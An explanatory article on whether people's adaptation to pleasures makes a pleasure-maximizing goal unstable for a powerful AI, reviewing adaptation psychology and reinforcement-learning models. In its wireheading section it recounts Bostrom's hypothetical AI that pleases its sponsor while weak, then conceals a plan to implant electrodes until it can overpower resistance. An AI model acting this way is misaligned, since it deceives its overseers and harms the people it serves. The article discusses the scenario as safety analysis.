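# Does hedonic adaptation undermine pleasure-maximizing goals for powerful AI?

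## What is a pleasure-maximizing goal, and why would adaptation matter to it?

A pleasure-maximizing goal ranks outcomes only by the total or average felt pleasure they contain, minus pain. Utilitarian philosophers have proposed such goals for individuals and governments since the eighteenth century. Writers on AI safety use them mostly as a test case, in which engineers tell a very capable AI system to make people happy and it does so by means nobody wanted.

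People tend to get used to what happens to them, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. An AI system trying to maximize people's pleasure would therefore have to keep providing new pleasures, find some that last, or stop people from adapting. Which of these would work is largely an empirical question about people.

### Terms from the psychology of happiness

Felt pleasure, or affect, is how good or bad experience feels from moment to moment, such as the relief of a hot shower after a cold walk or the pain of a toothache. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how well their life is going, usually given as a number from 0 to 10. The parent of a newborn may spend most of a night exhausted and irritable and still answer 8 the next morning. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) treats both as parts of "subjective well-being",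 the umbrella term in this research, but they do not always rise and fall together. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon) reports from comparisons of age groups in large surveys that positive feelings declined over a stretch of life in which satisfaction with work and home rose. A pleasure-maximizing goal counts only the feelings, so it would count the parent's exhaustion and irritability but not the 8.

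Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of a lasting change to affect a person's emotions less over time. *Hedonic Adaptation to Positive and Negative Experiences* (Lyubomirsky, 2011) gives the example of a new sports car, which pleases its owner less as time passes. Misfortunes also lose some of their emotional effect, and the often-cited definition in *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) covers both favorable and unfavorable circumstances.

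A set point is the personal baseline of happiness to which, on one influential theory, someone returns after good or bad events. If a cheerful person and a gloomy colleague get the same raise, both cheer up, but on this theory each would be back to their usual mood a year later. The blogger reductholism, in *the hedonic treadmill and set point*, objects that the philosopher David Pearce, who wants to "recalibrate" human happiness, conflates the set point with adaptation, which is the process of returning to it. Someone who wanted people to feel better could in principle slow adaptation or raise the set point, and these might call for different technology.

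### The goal, stated precisely

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a number, and the number should be proportional to the happiness in that world. Write h_i(t) for how good person i feels at time t, with zero for a neutral feeling and negative values for pain. The total version of the goal is then

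U = Σ_i ∫ h_i(t) dt,

which adds up each person's feelings over time and then adds up the persons. The average version divides U by the number of persons.

The total and average versions rank outcomes identically if the same people will exist whatever the AI does, but they can rank them differently if the AI can affect who exists. For example, suppose ten people each feel +6 and ten more could join them at +2, with everyone living equally long. Adding the newcomers would raise the total from 60 to 80 but lower the average from 6 to 4, so an AI maximizing the total would add them, while one maximizing the average would not.

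The formula also leaves open whose feelings go into the sum. It could cover one user, everyone now alive, everyone who will ever live, or every being that can feel.

How much adaptation matters depends on the period over which the AI adds up feelings. Suppose a raise lifts someone's feelings by 2 points. If the lift held for ten years, it would add 20 point-years to the total. If it instead halved at the end of each year, it would add just under 4. An AI that counted only the first day would score the two cases the same, and would overrate every pleasure that starts strong and fades. Counting the whole decade would give it a reason to care how fast pleasures fade.

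These choices already arise for today's AI systems, though no one has given them a formal goal of this kind. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that companies train language models on raters' choices between responses, which by default sets the horizon at the end of the turn and makes the current user the beneficiary. They add that because people habituate, a model that optimizes for momentary boosts may not produce lasting improvement.

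### Why some find the goal attractive

Much of the appeal of a pleasure-maximizing goal comes from hedonism, the view that how well someone's life goes depends only on pleasure and pain. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether AI systems could fare well or badly, lists hedonism as one of the three main theories of wellbeing, along with those based on desires and those based on a list of objective goods. Hedonists value felt pleasure for its own sake, not as a proxy for something else. The goal also reduces many competing aims to a single quantity, which is convenient for a machine that has to compare very different actions.

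The *Happiness* chapter of the AI Safety Book, a textbook from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives a more practical argument. People often choose badly for themselves, as when they procrastinate, overeat, or drink to escape their problems. Much of what affects their happiness, such as the incomes of those around them, is also outside their control. An impartial system that could analyze large amounts of data might do better.

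The textbook suggests that an AI might act on this by using a wellbeing function W, which assigns a number to each available action based on its effects on human wellbeing. Researchers have built narrow versions. They trained one model to rank video clips by how pleasant viewers found them, and another on written scenarios that human annotators had rated. In a scenario where a runaway train is heading for three people, the second model gave −4.6 to pulling a lever so that the train hits one person instead, and −7.9 to leaving the lever alone. The textbook also describes a ten-year-old girl who asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge. Alexa suggested touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. A wellbeing function would have scored that at about −6 and filtered it out.

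Using W as a filter is less demanding than maximizing it. The textbook describes an "artificial conscience" in which an AI keeps its ordinary objective but takes a penalty for any action whose wellbeing score falls below a threshold, so W needs to recognize only the terrible options. A system that maximizes W searches for the highest score it can find, so W has to be right about extreme and unfamiliar cases, and about how wellbeing changes over time. The score a model gives to "you win a literary prize" does not by itself show how the winner will feel the following spring. A lifetime also contains a daunting number of moments to account for. The textbook cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that, if the psychological present lasts about three seconds, a seventy-year life holds about half a billion waking moments.

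Recent proposals for AI that supports human flourishing do not make pleasure the only goal. Anderson and colleagues call immediate satisfaction an incomplete and sometimes misleading proxy. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues for making flourishing a technical target but cautions against systems that treat well-being as a single objective to maximize.

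### Bostrom's sponsor and the worry about wireheading

The textbook itself warns that a powerful AI tasked with increasing happiness "might wirehead humanity". Wireheading here means producing pleasure by directly stimulating the brain's reward system, originally with an electrode and in later usage also with drugs. (In machine learning, the word also covers an AI tampering with its own reward signal, which is a separate problem.) To an AI with this goal, wireheading people could look like the most straightforward way to raise each of those half a billion moments, though most people dislike the idea.

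Bostrom had set out the same worry in 2014. In a passage that also circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI has the final goal "make the project's sponsor happy." At first it can only do this by pleasing the sponsor in roughly the intended way, so it gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and makes money. As its abilities grow, it performs better and everyone becomes more confident in it. Its goal never changes, but it eventually becomes intelligent enough to work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would achieve that goal more fully and reliably. If it cannot yet overpower resistance, it may hide the plan until it can.

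Bostrom accepts that such an intelligent machine might understand what its sponsor meant. His answer, quoted in a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is that the AI's final goal is to make people happy, and what the programmers had in mind matters to it only as a means to that goal. The same commentary notes Richard Loosemore's criticism that this picture assumes a particular style of AI, which engineers need not build. The criticism has some force against the story as a forecast, because today's language models learn their behavior from examples and human feedback, and no one writes a final goal into their code. The story still holds as an analysis of which outcome would score highest if a system did have that goal and could do nearly anything.

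In the story, electrodes are supposed to work more *reliably* than good company and money. This assumes that the pleasure they produce does not fade through adaptation, a neuroscience question that the passage does not address.

### What an AI could change

An AI that wants more felt pleasure in the world has three levers, and adaptation affects each differently.

A pleasure-maximizing AI could change people's circumstances, such as their health, income, company, work and surroundings. The textbook's tamer suggestions, including better healthcare, higher literacy and more interesting jobs, are changes of this kind. Almost all the evidence on adaptation concerns these changes, since researchers study it by following people through raises, marriages, illnesses and similar events.

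The AI could instead use direct intervention, which acts on the brain or mood and leaves the person's circumstances as they are. Bostrom's electrodes are the extreme case, and a mood-altering drug is a familiar one. Findings about sports cars and raises do not settle whether a person would adapt to an intervention on the system that produces adaptation.

The remaining way to increase pleasure is to choose which minds exist. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a magazine article on Bostrom's book, recounts his example of an AI that maximizes human pleasure by filling vats with trillions of human dopamine circuits and continually dosing them with bliss-inducing chemicals. According to the textbook, digital minds, if they could feel anything, might be designed to be "less subject to boredom and habituation" than people are. An AI that could choose which minds exist would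 not need to overcome human adaptation, because it could replace the beings who adapt. Whether such minds would feel pleasure is disputed. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that today's language-based agents probably have no wellbeing in the hedonist's sense if pleasure is essentially a kind of feeling, but may have some if pleasure is an attitude towards things.

### When a target counts as stable

A pleasure-maximizing goal could go wrong even if pleasure never faded, for instance by leaving out other things people value. Whether it is a *stable* target is a narrower question that depends on three tests.

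- **Do the gains last?** If a new house makes its owner happier for three months, the AI has bought three months of pleasure and must then start again.
- **Does the measure keep tracking the thing meant?** No instrument reads felt pleasure directly, so an AI would have to work from ratings, behavior or brain signals. If people answer 7 out of 10 before and after a real improvement because their idea of a 7 has moved, the measure has come loose from the feeling.
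- **Does pursuit change the thing pursued?** Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that the memory of one romantic encounter with a perfect partner may forever diminish the satisfaction of later, ordinary ones. An AI that arranged the perfect evening would have made the rest of that person's evenings worse.

A goal can pass one test and fail another. For example, a drug might give lasting relief that doesn't show up in people's answers, or the answers might stay accurate while each dose makes the next less effective. The following sections apply these tests to the three levers.

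### Futile, or merely obstructed?

The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell gave the classic statement of the pessimistic view in 1971, when they introduced the image of a hedonic treadmill. Pleasure, they wrote in a line that Luhmann and Intelisano quote, is "by its very nature transient and, as a goal, an ever-receding illusion". Diener and colleagues explain that if the theory were simply true, people under a cruel dictatorship would be as satisfied as people in a stable democracy, and no effort to increase happiness would succeed in the long run. An AI with a pleasure-maximizing goal would then give most futures nearly the same score. It would have little reason to prefer a good society to a bad one, and its best remaining option would be the one Brickman and Campbell identified, a constant stream of new and better things.

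Few researchers now hold such a strong version of the theory. Luhmann and Intelisano report wide agreement that most people's happiness is stable but that lasting changes occur. The abstract of *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* lists divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability as events with lasting effects. An AI could therefore do lasting good by preventing these misfortunes, but it is less clear from this list how much it could add to a life that is already going well.

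The opposite intuition is that a powerful optimizer would treat adaptation as one more feature of the human nervous system to change. Because the pleasure gained from better circumstances fades, it would put its effort into methods whose effects last longer. On this view, adaptation leaves the goal intact but gives the system a reason to move from improving people's circumstances, which they find acceptable, to methods they find alarming, such as altering their nervous systems. The more completely people adapt to good circumstances, the stronger that reason becomes.

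This second view assumes that the fading can be removed without losing the pleasure. *Subjective functions* (2025), a paper on how agents might set their own objectives, discusses a reason to doubt this. In a 2014 study, Rutledge and colleagues found that people's momentary well-being during a gambling task depended strongly on recent prediction errors, the gaps between what they got and what they expected. One gambling task is weak evidence about pleasure in general. But if feeling good is partly a response to things going better than expected, then expectations that adjust to events are part of how pleasure works, and an AI that stopped the adjustment might also lose some of the pleasure.

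## Why do pleasures fade?

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for hedonic adaptation. Depending on which is at work, an AI that wanted pleasures to last would have to interfere with the point that feels neutral, the strength of a person's responses, or a process in the brain that opposes strong feelings. Economists and machine-learning researchers have also asked how the fading might be useful.

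### The moving neutral point

The psychologist Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory in the 1940s to explain perception. For example, the same object feels heavier to someone used to lifting light objects than to someone used to lifting heavy ones. Helson proposed that each person has an adaptation level, the level of a stimulus that currently feels neutral, which is an average of the stimuli the person has experienced. Each new stimulus is included in the average, so the neutral point moves toward what the person has been experiencing.

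Brickman and Campbell (1971) applied this to happiness in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*. As Luhmann and Intelisano recount, Brickman and Campbell added that people also compare what they get with how other parts of their lives are going and with what other people get. Someone earning more than ever can still be disappointed if their co-workers earn more. They concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because a low neutral point makes almost everything afterward feel good.

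Helson's average takes no account of when things happened. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that a fancy dinner last week should affect how someone judges tonight's meal more than one last year. They give a widely used version in which recent events weigh more:

AL(t) = a · X(t−1) + (1 − a) · AL(t−1)

u(t) = c + f(X(t) − AL(t))

The symbols have these meanings:

- X(t) is the person's actual circumstances at time t, in some unit such as income or hours of sunshine.
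- AL(t) is the adaptation level at time t.
- a is the speed of adaptation, between 0 and 1. At 0 the neutral point never moves, and at 1 it jumps straight to whatever the person had in the previous period.
- u(t) is how good the person feels about these circumstances.
- f turns the gap between circumstances and neutral point into a feeling. A gap of zero gives zero, and a larger gap never feels worse than a smaller one.
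- c is the part of the feeling that does not depend on comparison, and so does not fade.

Suppose someone has lived at a level of 50 for so long that it now feels neutral, and then moves permanently to 60. Let a be 0.2 and c be zero, and let f return the gap unchanged.

| Period | Circumstances, X | Neutral point, AL | Felt effect, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| 2 | 60 | 53.6 | 6.4 |
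| 3 | 60 | 54.88 | 5.12 |

Each period, the neutral point closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the feeling shrinks by a fifth. After ten periods, only about 1 of the original 10 units is left. If the person loses the improvement in period 4, the neutral point has by then reached 55.9, so going back to 50, which felt neutral before the improvement, feels like −5.9.

The equations describe the shape of the fading but not its speed, because a period could be a day or a year. Researchers have to estimate the speed from data, separately for each kind of change.

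The constant c represents pleasure that doesn't depend on comparison. Without it, an average pizza would give no pleasure to someone used to average pizza. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest a large c for things that are pleasant in themselves, like pizza and sex, and a small one for exam scores, where a grade slightly below one's usual can be upsetting. With c at 3, the felt effect in the example would be 13, 11, 9.4, then 8.12, eventually leveling off at 3. It was also 3 before the improvement, so going from 50 to 60 adds nothing permanent. On this model, the only way to produce a lasting gain is to give people more experiences with a high c.

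Real neutral points also shift less regularly than the equation implies. According to memoirs that Frederick and Loewenstein mention, Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing their circumstances with their old wealth. A Christmas bonus, by contrast, probably doesn't make January's ordinary salary feel disappointing. Anticipation can also affect the neutral point. Prisoners often find the last part of a sentence the hardest, presumably because they have begun to compare their cell with freedom. There is also some reason to use a higher value of a for gains than for losses, which would make good changes fade faster than bad ones.

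Some feelings grow stronger with repetition, an effect psychologists call sensitization. A disliked roommate can become more irritating each week. People also tend to like neutral things more after seeing or hearing them repeatedly. Experimenters have found this with photographs of faces and Pakistani folk music.

### A weaker response

A pleasure can also fade because the person responds less strongly to everything of that kind. Frederick and Loewenstein call this desensitization. In their equation it would change f, whereas ordinary adaptation changes AL.

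A higher neutral point and weaker responses can look identical at first. Suppose an improvement of 10 units used to feel like +10 and now feels like +5. A second improvement of 10 units would add 10 to the feeling if the neutral point has risen by 5, but only 5 if the person's responses have halved.

Frederick and Loewenstein use a prisoner to illustrate the difference between a shift in the neutral point and desensitization. On his first day in a seven-foot cell, he is so miserable that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly better. Once the seven-foot cell has become his neutral point, he is happier and also cares more about getting the larger one, because people are most sensitive to differences near neutral. A desensitized prisoner, one who is "hardened" or "jaded", would also suffer less, but he would have little motivation to change anything, including the size of his cell.

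A person whose neutral point has moved still enjoys a further improvement as much as the last one, but a jaded person gets less pleasure from every improvement. An AI would therefore have to restore a jaded person's capacity to respond before better circumstances could do much good.

### Comparison by range and rank

The psychologist Allen Parducci doubted that people compare things with an average at all. In his range-frequency theory, a judgement depends on where something falls between the worst and best cases, and on how many cases it beats. *Theories of Contextual Judgement* writes this as

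J = wR + (1 − w)F,

where R is the position within the range, from 0 at the worst case to 1 at the best, F is the rank on the same scale, and w is the weight on range, which experiments put at about 0.5.

Frederick and Loewenstein use the example of a salesman who earns $0, $95, $100, $100 and then $90 over five days. The fifth day is well above his average of $77, so it counts as a good day under Helson's theory. It lies nine tenths of the way up the range, so R is 0.9, but it ranks second from the bottom, so F is 0.25. With equal weights, J is about 0.58, only slightly above the middle of the scale.

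On this theory, a single extremely good event can make later ones less pleasant for a long time. If the salesman once had a $400 day, the range score of a $90 day would fall from 0.9 to about 0.23, while his average earnings over many days would barely change. However, Parducci's theory leaves out time, so it does not predict how quickly a new best day would lose its influence.

### An opposing process

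*An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) begins with an invented case. A woman finds a lump in her breast and is terrified. After some hours she is merely anxious. When her doctor tells her it is a blocked gland, she becomes euphoric and greets strangers, and only later returns to her usual self.

They find the same five stages in many strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant:

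1. The feeling rises quickly to a peak when its cause appears.
2. It declines, although the cause is still there.
3. It settles at a steady level for as long as the cause lasts.
4. When the cause stops, a feeling of the opposite kind takes over and peaks.
5. That after-effect dies away and the person returns to neutral.

They explain this with two processes that run in the brain at once. The a-process closely follows the cause of the feeling and stops when the cause stops. It sets off an opposing b-process, which starts late, builds slowly and fades slowly. The person feels the difference, a − b. Suppose a pleasure produces an a-process of 10, and the b-process gradually builds to 6. The person feels 10 at first and then settles at 4. When the pleasure ends, a drops to zero at once but b is still 6, so the person feels −6.

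Repetition strengthens the b-process but changes the a-process little. If b now builds to 9, the steady pleasure is only 1, and the feeling drops to −9 when it ends. Solomon and Corbit use this to explain why parachutists who were terrified on their first jumps later feel exhilarated for hours after landing. They also use it to explain addiction and love. New lovers feel ecstatic together and mildly lonely apart. A long-married couple may feel only comfortable together, but if one dies, the other may grieve intensely. In *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (1980), Solomon summarized the pattern as contrast, habituation and withdrawal.

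The best measurements come from dogs that received electric shocks. In early sessions, a shock raised some dogs' heart rates by 150 beats per minute. When it stopped, their heart rates often fell 20 to 30 beats below normal and recovered within about a minute. After several sessions, the shock hardly raised the heart rate, but the drop afterward sometimes exceeded 50 beats and recovery could take up to five minutes. The evidence on pleasures is less precise. Ducklings that repeatedly see and then lose a moving object they have become attached to give more and more distress cries, which fits the stronger aftereffect seen in the dogs. Solomon and Corbit say their account of love relies on "public lore".

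Luhmann and Intelisano note that the neutral point stays fixed in this theory. A pleasure fades because a separate process, the b-process, opposes it. Solomon and Corbit thought that surgery might eliminate a b-process, or that electrical or chemical stimulation might trigger one directly. If they were right, an AI that could act on the brain could in principle remove the b-process without altering the pleasure.

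### What fading might be for

Frederick and Loewenstein suggest two uses for hedonic adaptation. It protects the body, since prolonged fear or stress can contribute to ulcers and circulatory disease. It also keeps people sensitive to changes they can still make. A prisoner, for example, learns to care about two extra feet of floor.

Rayo and Becker's *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) models the second idea formally. In their 2005 draft, the example is a hunter-gatherer who looks for fruit and chooses whichever option he expects to make him happiest. Evolution "designs" the happiness function because people whose feelings led them to more fruit left more descendants.

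Two limits make the design difficult. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum, because a brain has a finite number of neurons. The hunter-gatherer also cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small threshold. Without the first limit, evolution could overcome the second by making feelings more intense, until even a small difference in fruit produced a noticeable difference in happiness.

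With both limits, it matters which range of outcomes happiness is most sensitive to. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1, and our hunter-gatherer cannot notice differences below 0.05. If the scale stretches evenly from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit, a tree with 15 pieces gives only 0.03 more happiness than a tree with 12, and the two feel the same. If the scale covers only 10 to 20 pieces, the difference is 0.3 and the choice is easy. But that scale becomes useless in a season when every tree has 50 pieces, so the range has to shift as the opportunities change.

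Rayo and Becker prove that, under their assumptions, the best function is the most extreme version of this. Happiness is at its minimum below a benchmark and at its maximum above it. As the perception threshold shrinks toward zero, the benchmark approaches the amount the person should expect after choosing as well as possible. If conditions tend to persist, the best estimate of today's harvest is yesterday's harvest, so people feel good only when they beat their own recent past. If everyone shares the same weather, the harvests of neighbors help to separate good choices from good luck, so people also compare themselves with others. When both apply, the benchmark is

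own last result + neighbors' average now − neighbors' average last time.

A neighbor who has just become richer hurts, but one who has always been richer does not.

In these examples, expected happiness is the same in every period, however much the person has. When the benchmark works properly, feeling successful stays about as hard as before. If this fully described people, no permanent improvement in their circumstances could make them permanently happier.

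Rayo and Becker also consider what happens if people realize that their benchmarks move. If the benchmark follows past results, doing worse today makes tomorrow's results feel better, and a tax policy that made incomes rise over a lifetime might increase long-term happiness. If the benchmark follows what people could have expected, the policy would have no effect, because they would expect the rise.

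The proof shows only that a moving benchmark is the best design given the two limits, not that human feelings evolved for this reason or that people's happiness is as purely relative as the optimal function. It explains adaptation to things outside anyone's control, such as a disability, only by treating them as part of what a person should now expect. The model also has no constant like c and assumes that all happiness serves to guide choice.

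### Simulated agents that get used to things

A different explanation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a computer program, or agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn numerical rewards. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether an agent would learn better if its own sense of reward adapted. They kept an objective reward, which measured how well the agent was really doing, and gave the agent a subjective reward to learn from. The subjective reward could include up to three parts:

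- the objective reward itself;
- the objective reward minus what the agent had learned to expect from that action, which corresponds to habituation;
- the objective reward minus a fixed aspiration level, which corresponds to comparison with a standard.

The agents searched for food in a grid of 49 squares with walls, poison and traps. Food was worth 1, poison −1 and an empty square 0. The researchers tried over a thousand combinations of the three parts and reported the best agent of each type. In one environment, the agent lived for 2,500 steps and the food stayed in place. In another, the agent lived for 5,000 steps and the food moved every 1,250 steps. The figures below are the average objective reward the agents collected.

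| What the agent learned from | Food stays put | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Habituation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Habituation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Most of the benefit came from comparing rewards with an aspiration level. An agent that aspires to 0.9 values an empty square at −0.9, so it avoids squares it has already visited and tries new ones. If it learned only from the objective reward, it would treat every empty square as neutral and wander until it found the food by chance.

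Habituation helped mainly when the world changed. In a smaller test with four squares, the agent that learned only from the objective reward came to value the food's location so highly that it lingered there long after the food moved, and it still had not found the new location when its life ended 50 steps later. The agent with comparison alone lost interest quickly and found the food, and the agent with both comparison and habituation found it sooner still. Habituation also helped when food was scarce, because it corrected a pessimism that sometimes led agents with comparison alone to take needless detours around the food.

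Dubey and colleagues then treated an agent's subjective reward as its happiness. On that assumption, successful agents were often moderately unhappy. When the values of ten options kept changing, the best agent's aspirations rose throughout its life. It collected the most objective reward, but its subjective reward kept falling. When the options were nearly identical, comparison made agents less happy without helping them choose. Agents with very low aspirations were happy but did badly.

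These experiments show that a fading reward signal can improve one simple kind of learner, but not that good learning requires dissatisfaction. In a task with ten options whose values stayed fixed, a standard algorithm that tracks its own uncertainty, without aspirations, beat every agent that had them. It did worse than those agents after the options suddenly changed, but it wasn't designed for such changes. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that equating subjective reward with happiness blurs the difference between wanting, the drive to get something, and liking, the pleasure of having it. The simulations bear most directly on why people would keep *wanting* more.

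### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make fading part of what happiness is. They define an agent's happiness at a given moment as the difference between how well things turn out and how well it expected them to:

happiness = r + γV(new) − V(old).

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V(old) is the total future reward it predicted beforehand, and V(new) is what it predicts now. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Machine-learning researchers call the whole expression the temporal difference error, and many learning algorithms use it to correct their predictions.

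In one of their examples, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small pleasant surprise, but she now expects a far worse future, so she is unhappy overall.

An agent that gets a reward of 10 at every step forever, with γ at 0.9, has a discounted total reward of 100. If the agent at first expects only 50, its happiness is 10 + 45 − 50 = 5. Once it has learned to expect 100, its happiness is 10 + 90 − 100 = 0. Daswani and Leike prove more generally that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. Good luck can still raise its happiness above zero, but bad luck offsets this on average. They interpret the hedonic treadmill as people learning to predict their new circumstances correctly. The definition does not explain why some people stay happier than others.

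Daswani and Leike use "pleasure" only for the reward itself, so the well-informed agent has a constant pleasure of 10 and no happiness. Whether a pleasure-maximizing goal aims at something that fades depends on which of these quantities corresponds to what a person feels. Daswani and Leike explicitly set aside the question of conscious experience.

Evidence from people gives some support to the prediction error, at least for moment-to-moment ratings. Daswani and Leike tested their definition on Rutledge and colleagues' gambling task, which 18,420 people played on their phones while rating their happiness. The definition had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model that added up rewards. They call this inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions. In *Momentary subjective well-being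 depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) designed a task that could separate the models better, by making the size of a reward unrelated to its probability. People's happiness depended on whether they won more often than they had learned to expect, not on how large the rewards were. A laboratory task cannot show whether the same is true of lasting circumstances, such as a good marriage or a warm house.

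*Subjective functions*, a December 2025 paper by the psychologist Samuel Gershman, uses prediction errors to explain how an agent might choose its own goals. The agent looks for goals that will turn out better than it currently expects. A goal's attraction is U = V − V̂, where V is its true value and V̂ is the agent's estimate of that value. Once the estimate is accurate, U is zero and the agent moves on to another goal. Similarly, a person who has solved a maze does not usually stay at the exit to relive the success, but an agent that simply maximized reward would stay if the exit kept giving reward.

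This also makes self-deception unrewarding. An agent that could choose its own rewards might declare everything wonderful, but it would soon come to expect that and gain nothing more. Gershman cites hedonic adaptation as consistent with the proposal, but says the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm. Like the simulations of Dubey and colleagues, the proposal is mainly about what an agent pursues, so it gives only indirect support to any claim about what feels good.

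Gershman also describes a mixed version, V − (1 − α)V̂ with α between 0 and 1, in which familiar goals keep some of their attraction. When the estimate V̂ is accurate, αV remains, so at an α of 0.3 a thoroughly familiar goal keeps 30 percent of its value. This remainder grows with the value of the goal, unlike Frederick and Loewenstein's c, which stays the same however much circumstances improve. If human pleasure works like Gershman's formula, permanently better circumstances would leave people permanently better off, though by less than they felt at first, whereas under Frederick and Loewenstein's formula the benefit would eventually disappear.

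## Do people really return to a set point?

Researchers can measure people's happiness before and after their lives change to test whether better circumstances make them happier in the long term. But for decades, the best-known evidence came from a study that measured happiness only afterward.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*, compared 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery with 22 controls who had not won and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls. The accident victims were less happy than either group, but their average happiness rating was still above the middle of the scale.

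Many psychologists took this as proof that people adapt to almost anything. According to psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's chapter *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (Replication Index, 2026), an influential 1984 review cited the study as showing that winners were no happier, and quadriplegics no less happy, than anyone else.

This is wrong for the accident victims, who were less happy than the controls. Luhmann and Intelisano put the gap at d = 0.75, or three quarters of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). With a gap that size, the average control is happier than about three out of four accident victims.

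With only 22 lottery winners and 22 controls, a difference had to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real but moderate gain in happiness. The researchers also had no measure of anyone's happiness before the win or the accident, so they could not tell whether the winners had become happier and then adapted, had never become happier, or had differed from the controls all along.

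The winners did take significantly less pleasure than the controls in everyday events. This fits Parducci's idea that one extremely good event makes ordinary ones feel worse, but the result comes from the same small, one-time comparison.

### Happiness in twins

The psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen proposed the term "set point" in a 1996 study of twins. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in happiness, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. The heritability of happiness is the share of people's differences in happiness that genes account for.

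Lykken and Tellegen estimated the heritability of wellbeing at 80 percent and suggested that trying to become happier might be "as futile as trying to be taller". Luhmann and Intelisano point out that this estimate applies only to the stable component of wellbeing, the part of a person's score that persists over the years. Someone's answer on a particular day also reflects recent events and passing moods. Across studies, the heritability of wellbeing averages 30 to 40 percent, slightly below that of personality. Estimates for momentary feelings range from 0 to 35 percent.

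The size of the stable component reconciles these numbers. A 2015 meta-analysis that Luhmann and Intelisano cite attributes 52 percent of the variance in life satisfaction and 42 percent in affect to stable influences. Eighty percent of those shares is about 42 and 34 percent of the total variance. On this estimate, lasting inherited differences explain only about a third of the variation in how people feel at a given time.

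People could become happier even if happiness were highly heritable, because heritability describes differences within a population, not its average. Suppose an AI gave everyone excellent health care, a good income and a quiet home. Any remaining differences in happiness would be mostly genetic, so heritability would rise, even if everyone had become much happier. Height is highly heritable, yet people in many countries have grown taller as nutrition improved. Identical twins often differ in happiness, which suggests that genes set a range instead of a single point.

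The Replication Index chapter describes a study that followed more than 800 married couples for 20 years. Although spouses are not related to each other, their wellbeing tended to change in the same direction, especially their satisfaction with things they shared, such as income and housing. If each spouse's wellbeing had only fluctuated around an individual set point, there would be no reason to expect these changes to match.

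### How much people change

If everyone had a fixed set point, the happiest people in a group should still be the happiest many years later. Researchers check this with the correlation between two measurements of the same people, which is 1 if the ordering stays exactly the same and 0 if the first measurement doesn't help predict the second. Luhmann and Intelisano report that for both life satisfaction and affect, this correlation falls as the time between measurements grows and levels off at about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for personality.

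A 2026 twin study, *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence*, similarly found that about 60 percent of the variance in adolescents' wellbeing at each measurement came from influences that changed over time.

Averages can hide large differences between people. In long-running surveys, most people's life satisfaction is fairly stable, but about 20 percent have large, lasting rises or falls during the study. Average happiness has also risen or fallen in countries that went through great economic or political change, such as Russia and Greece.

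Stability also seems to depend on how happy someone is. In *Resilience of self-reported life satisfaction*, Kubiszewski, Zakariyya and colleagues (2020) examined 12,643 Australians who had rated their life satisfaction in at least eight annual surveys. They used the standard deviation to measure how much each person's ratings varied from year to year.

| Person's average life satisfaction | Share of people | Typical year-to-year variation, in points |
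|---|---|---|
| 6.5 to 10 | 91% | 0.87 |
| 4.5 to 6.4 | 9% | 1.54 |
| Below 4.5 | under 1% | 1.96 |

Kubiszewski and colleagues conclude that set-point theory applies mainly to people who are already satisfied. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since someone who usually answers 9 can go up by only one point. Still, the least satisfied people's answers vary the most, which suggests that they are not stuck at a low set point and that their circumstances, or their reactions to them, could improve.

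These figures can't establish whether people adapt. A person's score can stay the same for ten years because they got used to changes in their life or because little changed.

### Following people through events

A better test is to measure the same people repeatedly, wait for something important to happen to some of them, and see whether they return to their earlier level. Many influential studies did not do this. In 1996, for example, Suh, Diener and Fujita found that only events from the past three months predicted people's current wellbeing, and concluded that most events lose their effect within that time. Luhmann and Intelisano object that the study never tracked how any individual's wellbeing changed. *Navigating life’s twists and turns* (2025) found that life events were more weakly linked to wellbeing the longer ago they had happened, but it too compared different people at one time.

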